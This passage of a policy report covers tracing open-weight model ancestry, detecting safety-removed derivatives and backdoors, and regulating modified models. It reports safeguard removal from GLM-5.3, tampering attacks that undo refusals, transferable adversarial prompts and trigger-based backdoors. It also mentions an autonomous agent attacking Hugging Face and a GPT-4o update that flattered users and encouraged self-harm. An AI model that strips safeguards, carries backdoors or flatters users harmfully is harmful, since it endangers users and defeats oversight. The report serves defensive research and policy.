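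In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face's systems with tens of thousands of actions. Fortune (2026) reported that the guardrails on American models hindered the company's defenders, who turned to a Chinese open model instead. This is a good argument for giving defenders access to less restricted models, but a weaker one for publishing models that refuse nothing, since a company could also give verified defenders special access.

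Another argument, made by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert and summarised in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), is that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, particularly if it ran on the attacker's own computer.

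Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't justify the risk, partly because developers lose control of a model once they release it. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, described feeling "a bit torn" to Stokel-Walker. Arditi reportedly wants researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards. Such methods would suit a novelist or a security tester who needs a model to be less cautious about one subject, but not someone who wants to study a model with no safeguards.

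### What ancestry shows about refusals

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that a harmless derivative and a safety-removed one can match their parent's weights equally well, so someone has to test a model's behaviour to find out whether it still refuses harmful requests. If the official version refuses 95% of them and a derivative refuses 7.5%, 20 requests would normally reveal the difference, because the official version would refuse about 19 and the derivative one or two. Smaller changes take more requests to detect, and the requests have to cover many subjects, because a publisher might remove refusals about hacking and leave those about weapons.

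A model that answers every request may have had its safety training removed, or it may never have had any, as was true of the first LLaMA. A platform that knows the model's parent can give both models the same requests and see whether the derivative refuses less. Even if it does, the publisher may not have intended the change, since ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

Ancestry could also reduce the amount of testing. Quantization mostly preserves a model's behaviour, so once a platform has tested a safety-removed model, it has a good idea of how the compressed copies behave. The difficulty is that a compressed copy, C, will closely resemble both the official model, O, and the safety-removed version, R. The calculation that recovers the proportions of a merge could separate them:

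α = (C − O) · (R − O) / |R − O|²

The result, α, should be near 0 if the copy came from the official model and near 1 if it came from the safety-removed one. Suppose the official model has only two weights, (1.00, 2.00), the safety-removed version has (1.20, 1.90), and the copy has (1.19, 1.92). The differences from the official model are (0.20, −0.10) and (0.19, −0.08), so α is 0.046/0.05, or 0.92. In a real model, the rounding errors mostly cancel. Bin Adil and Aamir tested their version of this calculation on merged models, so a platform would need to check that it works on compressed safety-removed models before relying on it.

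If nobody has yet identified a derivative as a safety-removed version, an investigator can compare its weights with its parent's. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a method that subtracts the parent's weights from the derivative's and finds the directions in which they differ most. These directions tend to correspond to behaviour learned during fine-tuning. The method then monitors the running model for activations that point strongly in those directions. In models trained to forget a topic, it detected questions about that topic with up to 95.42% accuracy. In commercial chat models, it revealed a fine-tuning focus on mathematics, emoji and prompts for an image generator.

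This comes much closer to showing what changed between parent and child, but someone still has to interpret the directions. It works only if the investigator has identified the parent and has its weights.

### A fingerprint based on refusals

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, propose using one measurement both to trace a model's ancestry and to detect tampering. They give a model thousands of harmful and harmless requests and record the average difference in its internal activations between the two groups. They condense this difference into one list of numbers, the fingerprint, and compare models by the cosine similarity of their fingerprints. Like other comparisons of activations, this requires access to the model's weights.

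In the main test, published in February 2026, the method matched each of 76 derivatives to the correct base family out of six. The derivatives were popular quantized copies, LoRA adapters, fine-tunes and merges. This is no improvement on older methods, since *HuRef* and *REEF* also identified every family correctly on a separate set of 48 cases.

The potential advantage is that the score might fall when someone removes a model's refusals. The table shows the similarities Xu and Sheng measured. The scores for the distilled and pruned models compare them with a quantized copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which should be nearly identical to the original for this purpose.

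| Type of model | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Quantized copies | 0.97–0.99 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.80–0.96 |
| Other fine-tunes | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merges | 0.67–0.79 |
| Distilled model built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 |
| Two safety-removed models | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Pruned model | 0.30 |
| Unrelated models | −0.02 to 0.03 |

Both models with safety training removed were still far more similar to the reference than unrelated models were. At Xu and Sheng's suggested cut-off of 0.2, the test would place both in the right family. The fingerprint therefore seems to weaken but survive when refusals are removed, although two models are far too few to show how often it does.

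Xu and Sheng also describe the drop to about 0.5 as a sign of tampering, but their results support this less well. The pruned model scored lower than the safety-removed ones, and the distilled model scored only slightly higher. A platform that treated every score below 0.6 as tampering would wrongly accuse the publishers of the pruned and distilled models. Pruning and distillation might also have weakened the models' refusals, but the fingerprint can't show whether they did.

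The paper also tested only two safety-removed models. Both came from Llama 3 8B, but the paper's list of base models includes Llama 3.1 8B, not Llama 3 8B. If the researchers used Llama 3.1 as the reference, the difference between versions could explain some of the drop. A fair test would take many safety-removed models, along with harmless fine-tunes of the same parents, and compare each with its actual parent.

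The researchers didn't test the method against someone trying to erase the fingerprint, and they warn that a future way of removing refusals could destroy it. Comparing the large weight tables looks like a safer way to trace ancestry because it doesn't depend on the behaviour most likely to have changed. A platform that already has the model can send it harmful requests to see whether it refuses.

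### Weaknesses passed from parent to child

A derivative can inherit its parent's weaknesses along with its abilities. Ogawa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues on adversarial prompts, which are texts optimised to make a model misbehave. In that study, prompts developed on a base model worked better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts developed on unrelated models did. An attacker who knows which public model a private service is built on can therefore develop attacks on the public weights and try them on the service. Defenders can use the same knowledge to test a base model's derivatives as soon as someone finds a new attack on the base model.

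*As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) reports a similar effect in image models. Images altered slightly to mislead a public base model also misled many models built from it, across four tasks. For some derivatives, images developed on a base model with a different design did more damage than images developed on the matching one, so a defender who tested only attacks from the exact parent would have missed the more damaging ones.

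The direction of descent matters when a flaw first appears during fine-tuning. Suppose one developer fine-tunes model A into B, and another fine-tunes B into C. A flaw introduced in making B can pass to C but can't have reached A. If investigators find the flaw in C, they can test B and A to find out where it began. If it began in B, they can then check B's other descendants.

Backdoors are a particular concern because ordinary testing can miss them. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. It works much like a planted fingerprint but usually has a harmful purpose. A safety-removed model could contain one, and its users would have little reason to suspect it if the model otherwise did what they wanted. Comparing the model with its parent can expose a backdoor, but Ogawa and colleagues note that Zhong and Raghunathan's detection method works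 less well without the parent's weights. Someone checking a renamed copy with no recorded parent would have to trace its ancestry before using the method properly.

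## What developers, platforms and regulators can do after weights have spread

Nobody can recall a model once other people have copied its weights. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI could restore the previous version because it runs the model on its own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights and more than 3 million downloads a month, which the company couldn't have withdrawn in the same way. Developers therefore have to do most of their work before release. Platforms and regulators can still act on the copies, provided they can tell which models the copies came from.

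### Releasing a model in stages

On 14 August 2026, Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from software flaws, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws and hadn't expected its ability to exploit them to grow so much.

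Over the next two weeks, selected security partners used GLM-5.3 in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. The German site KIberblick reported that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

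The two-week delay gave defenders a head start. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, and software maintainers can fix the ones they hear about before attackers have the same tool. But that is a short time to write fixes and get users to install them.

The delay was less useful for the safeguards. Some of them screened requests or monitored the model's work, but anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave these out. Z.ai had also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, but within about a month of the release, Anthropic's researchers were getting past those refusals with simple techniques. Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the public weights.

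Z.ai keeps a little control over large companies through GLM-5.3's licence. Only firms with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service, according to the Chinese news site IT Home. To enforce this against a firm that had renamed the model, Z.ai would need to show, probably from outputs alone, that the firm's service ran on a GLM-5.3 derivative.

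In a staged release, lineage evidence is needed mainly when early partners receive the weights themselves. The developer can then plant a different fingerprint in each partner's copy. These fingerprints stop being useful on the day of the public release, when everyone gets the same file.

Casper and colleagues describe intermediate stages of release that keep control for longer. A developer can publish most of a model's layers and run the rest on its own servers, but the two parts must then communicate for every token, and attackers can already reconstruct small hidden portions of small models. A developer can also publish the weights in encrypted form, so that the model works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current systems can do this for models with tens of millions of weights, but GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, more than 10,000 times as many.

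### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the best-known test of this approach, used models trained on data filtered to remove text on biology that could help with weapons as well as medicine. According to the paper, the models kept their general abilities but scored low on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining, on 300 million tokens, meant to restore the knowledge. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, although Casper and colleagues note that it also removed many harmless documents.

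Later work suggests that developers can filter training data more precisely. *DETER* (2026) cites research by Rathi and Radford, who removed individual tokens from training instead of whole documents. This achieved the same effect with less damage to other knowledge, and it worked better in larger models. The filtering was less effective when it started partway through training.

In the Singapore Consensus, a July 2026 statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) called careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. However, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies such as offensive language, and one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss had little effect. Hacking, the ability that worried Z.ai, would be especially hard to filter out because people need much of the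 same knowledge to defend software. Even a model trained without material on a subject can answer questions about it if the user pastes in a textbook chapter or connects the model to a search engine.

Resistance to thousands of steps of retraining may be weaker protection than it sounds, because Casper and colleagues estimate that this much retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker also has to collect suitable text, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

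Developers vary widely in how they select data for safety. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, each from a different organisation, and found that six mentioned such selection, some in only a few sentences. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a newer model, describes removing personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for particular harms for future work.

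Ancestry matters because a developer's data filter covers only the training that the developer carries out. A model built on another firm's base model keeps whatever the base had already learned. A buyer who wants a model without knowledge of biological weapons therefore needs the complete chain of parents and a record of the data used at each step. Comparing weights can identify missing parents, but only the developers can supply the data records. In principle, they could also provide a cryptographic proof that they excluded certain data, but this still takes too much computation for a large model.

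*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that could complicate lineage testing. During training, the developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights, then deletes those weights from the public version and keeps the complete version for trusted users. The two versions share nearly all their weights, so if the complete one leaked, a general comparison would match it to the public release. An investigator would have to check the weights deleted from the public version to notice the difference.

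### Training meant to resist tampering

A developer who discovers a dangerous ability after training can try to remove it or train the model so that its refusals are hard to undo, but neither method works reliably yet.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against it. They searched for the most damaging settings of each attack and ignored results in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. They rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a full and convincing answer). For every model, at least one attack produced an average score above 0.74.

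That search for settings helps explain why earlier results looked better. Developers of these defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile training. When other researchers attack the models, the best defences last several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. A defence that holds against the attack its designers expected can still fail when an attacker changes the learning rate or the training examples.

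*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, November 2026) reports on attempts to delete knowledge from finished models. Using harmless stand-ins, such as geography and Perl programming, Proud and Fram looked for a method that removed the ability, survived retraining and left related skills intact. No method they tested did all three. Some models that refused to answer a question could still recognise the right answer when asked in another way. They also found that saving a model at lower precision can round away a small edit, so developers should test the file they publish and not just the version in training.

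Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) judged in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that risk mitigation for open-weight models "remain[s] immature". The newer results support that judgement, at least for changes made after the main training. They don't show that tamper resistance is impossible, and the largest models in these studies are much smaller than GLM-5.3.

To learn whether a defence works outside the laboratory, a developer would have to find derivatives of its model and test whether they still refuse harmful requests. It could search public platforms by declared parent and then by weights, but it would miss private copies, including any used by a careful criminal. Few developers seem to do this. None of the ten language-model reports mentioned tamper-resistant training or tracing derivatives, and only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss described tests of what a hostile user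 could do by retraining the model. Some companies may have done such work without reporting it.

### Checking parentage at upload

A platform is better placed than a developer to trace derivatives because it already holds everyone's files. Hugging Face could compare the weights of each new upload with those of known base models, suggest a parent when the uploader names none, and flag a declared parent that doesn't match. Signatures and bills of materials would make honest publishers' records more reliable, but only comparing weights in this way could find a parent that an uploader had left out.

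The cost depends on how long each check takes. As an illustration, suppose it takes two minutes to compare one repository with a fixed collection of bases:

2.9 million repositories × 2 minutes = 5.8 million minutes, or about 4,030 machine-days

A hundred machines could check all 2.9 million models in about 40 days. Five machines could then keep up with new uploads, which would arrive at about 3,000 a day at the 2025 rate of 1.1 million new repositories a year. Comparing every model with every other would take far more work, because 2.9 million models form about 4.2 trillion pairs. Casper and colleagues consider it impractical to map a whole platform with current methods and infrastructure.

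Errors are a bigger problem than computing. If the search wrongly links 1% of unrelated models to a base, it could produce up to 29,000 false matches across the site. The number would be lower because many of the models do descend from one of the bases. Reviewing 29,000 matches at ten minutes each would take one person nearly three years. If the 1% error rate instead applied to each comparison with one of modelDNA's 37 bases, up to 900,000 models could get a false match.

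With a false positive rate of one in a million for the whole search, the platform would expect about three false matches. Zhu and colleagues' tests can produce p-values far below one in a million for models with a shared ancestor, so a platform could pick candidates with a quick similarity score and confirm them with a stricter test. It would still miss models whose parent isn't in the collection.

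Uploaders could also try to disguise a copy, adjusting it until the check no longer found a match. A platform might limit this by hiding the exact score. Even an imperfect check would catch many cases where an uploader carelessly left out the parent model, which probably account for a large share of the missing parents.

### Passing warnings, removals and access rules to descendants

If researchers find a backdoor in a popular fine-tune, a platform that has a family tree of its models could put a warning on that model's page and on the page of every model made from it. The platform needs to know which model in each linked pair was made from the other, or it could flag the unaffected parent as well.

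Errors in tracing a model's ancestry compound with each generation. Horwitz and colleagues' method found the right parent for about 80% of models in two language-model families. If errors are independent, it would trace a model correctly through two generations about 64% of the time and through three about 51% of the time. That may be accurate enough for a notice that says a model might be affected and asks its publisher to check, but not for automatic removal.

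Even a correct lineage link may not justify removing a model, since further training can weaken a backdoor and a merge may contain only a small share of the affected model. The platform should test a descendant for the fault before removing it. Lineage evidence would still save work by narrowing millions of models to perhaps a few hundred. This matters because testing is expensive, and Casper and colleagues note that platforms already struggle to find the models that break their rules.

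Platforms can also gate a model, requiring users to accept conditions or wait for approval before downloading it. The gate does little if someone has posted an ungated compressed copy elsewhere on the same site. The platform could apply the parent model's gate to its close descendants, but this would affect many people who had done nothing wrong. The gate would also have to be in place before the first download. LLaMA's weights leaked after a week of gated access, and removing a gated model from one site has no effect on a torrent.

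In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that the site will stay open to models from every developer and won't require Nvidia's chips. He also writes that the company can help improve safety and model evaluation, but the announcement contains no plan to verify models' parents or change the rules on models whose safeguards have been removed.

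EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face still needed regulators' clearance. The US Justice Department is examining whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). If the deal goes through, Nvidia could easily afford the computing to check every model's ancestry. It would also have a conflict of interest, because it has published more than 500 models on the site and would be judging its competitors' models as well as its own. Publishing the test and letting outsiders repeat it would reduce that concern.

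### Legal duties on people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and publishing a summary of the training data. Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too, but then has to answer only for the modification. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested where to draw the line. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original:

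modifier's training computing / original's training computing > 1/3

Fine-tuning Alpaca took 24 GPU-hours, compared with 82,000 to train its base model, LLaMA 7B, a ratio of about 0.0003. The Stanford group would have needed more than 27,000 GPU-hours to cross the one-third threshold. Cursor says about a quarter of the computing for Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into its own training, which gives a ratio of about 3, nine times the threshold.

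Applying the rule requires knowing which model is the parent and how much computing went into both models. A lineage test can identify the parent. The modifier has to supply the computing figure for its own work, but the original developer may never have published one for the parent. In that case the guidelines use a third of the Act's general thresholds instead, which is about 3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3 × 10²⁴ for one that the Act presumes to pose systemic risk.

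The rule is easy to state, but the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the result is. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost about $1,200, a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model, and merging requires no training. A series of small changes can also avoid the rule. If five developers each fine-tune the previous one's model using a tenth of the original computing, the added training totals half the original computing, yet none of the five has exceeded the threshold.

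California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. The wording leaves some doubt about whether someone who slightly alters another developer's frontier model has to count the original training. This matters less in practice because the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

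Many open models probably fall below the threshold anyway. A common estimate of training computing is six operations per active weight per token. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its weights for each token, so reaching 10²⁶ operations would take:

10²⁶ / (6 × 40 billion) ≈ 417 trillion tokens

That is more than ten times as much text as developers have typically reported using. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, and Z.ai hasn't said how much it used, but the law probably doesn't cover GLM-5.3 and its derivatives, despite their hacking ability.

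New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the developer had spent more than $5 million on computing. If a developer denied distilling a model, the state would have had to prove which model was trained on the other's outputs, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for shared weights. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

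An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went much further on derivatives. It would have required the developer of a very large model to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from both the original and other people's modified copies. Responsibility would have passed to a fine-tuner only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care that people could trace a derivative's harmful actions back to that derivative, which would have made lineage tracing part of the law.

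Critics argued that the bill would discourage open releases, because no developer can control what strangers do with public weights. Supporters saw that lack of control as a reason to think harder before releasing a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law based on size and cost could create a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

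### When the modifier is anonymous

Suppose someone using a throwaway account removes the safeguards from an open model, and a fraudster later uses a compressed copy of it. The fraudster is responsible for the fraud. Under the Commission's guideline, the person who altered the model probably isn't a provider, because the change took so little computing. Even if the law imposed duties on that person, a regulator would have to identify them first, which neither weight comparisons nor the developer's planted fingerprints can do.

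That leaves the original developer, the platform and any business that uses the model. The developer is easy to find, and lineage evidence can link the copy to the developer's model, but the developer's duties under current law mostly concern the version it released. A platform may have the uploader's email and IP addresses, which an investigator could seek through the courts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform generally isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, and governments can't require it to monitor everything its users post.

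Regulators can usually identify and contact a business that builds a product on the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a business sometimes counts as the model's provider, for instance when the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the business sells a product containing the model there. A firm that downloaded a renamed derivative might not know about the exclusion, so it would have good reason to check the model's ancestry before using it. A regulator could ask to see the results.

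### The policy positions

People who want to restrict the most capable open releases point out that a mistaken release can't be undone. Three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-leading hacking skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells access to competing models, but the results on tampering support part of the argument for restriction, because developers can't yet rely on safeguards to survive release. A government could require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed and to withhold the weights if the result is too dangerous. Such a rule would need little evidence of lineage, because it would apply to a known company before any copies exist. However, further training could still turn a permitted model into a derivative that is too dangerous.

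A rule limiting releases of open models would take useful models away from researchers and defenders, and it wouldn't bind developers in other countries. A US rule, for example, would not have stopped Z.ai. Axios reported that the US government appeared in August to be considering ways to regulate open models.

Supporters of open weights would rather prepare society for misuse. Huang argues that open models let universities, small companies and public institutions build on advanced AI without training every model from scratch, and that they can strengthen cybersecurity. His company, Nvidia, also benefits because people need chips to run these models. Some evidence suggests that fears of misuse have been premature. In July 2026 the US and British AI safety institutes found that the open model Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed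 models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. But this finding soon became less reassuring. In Z.ai's own tests the following month, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

The Singapore Consensus recommends preparing for misuse by fixing software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, so nobody has to trace it first. Lineage data would still help governments see which models are spreading and decide where to spend money, even if a few links were wrong. But some harms are hard to prepare for. Software updates don't protect the victims of synthetic child sexual abuse images, for example, and modified open models have become the most common tools for making these images, according to Casper and colleagues.

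A third group would regulate the companies that host models or build products on them. This leaves developers free to publish and focuses on organisations that regulators can find. It could also have a large effect, since three accounts made about half of the redistributed copies in 10a Labs' study of safety-removed models. This approach relies the most on lineage evidence, because hosts would have to recognise renamed or compressed copies and defend their decisions when uploaders objected. Large platforms could probably afford this, but small ones might close or stop accepting uploads. People determined to share a forbidden model could go back to torrents, which is how LLaMA first spread.
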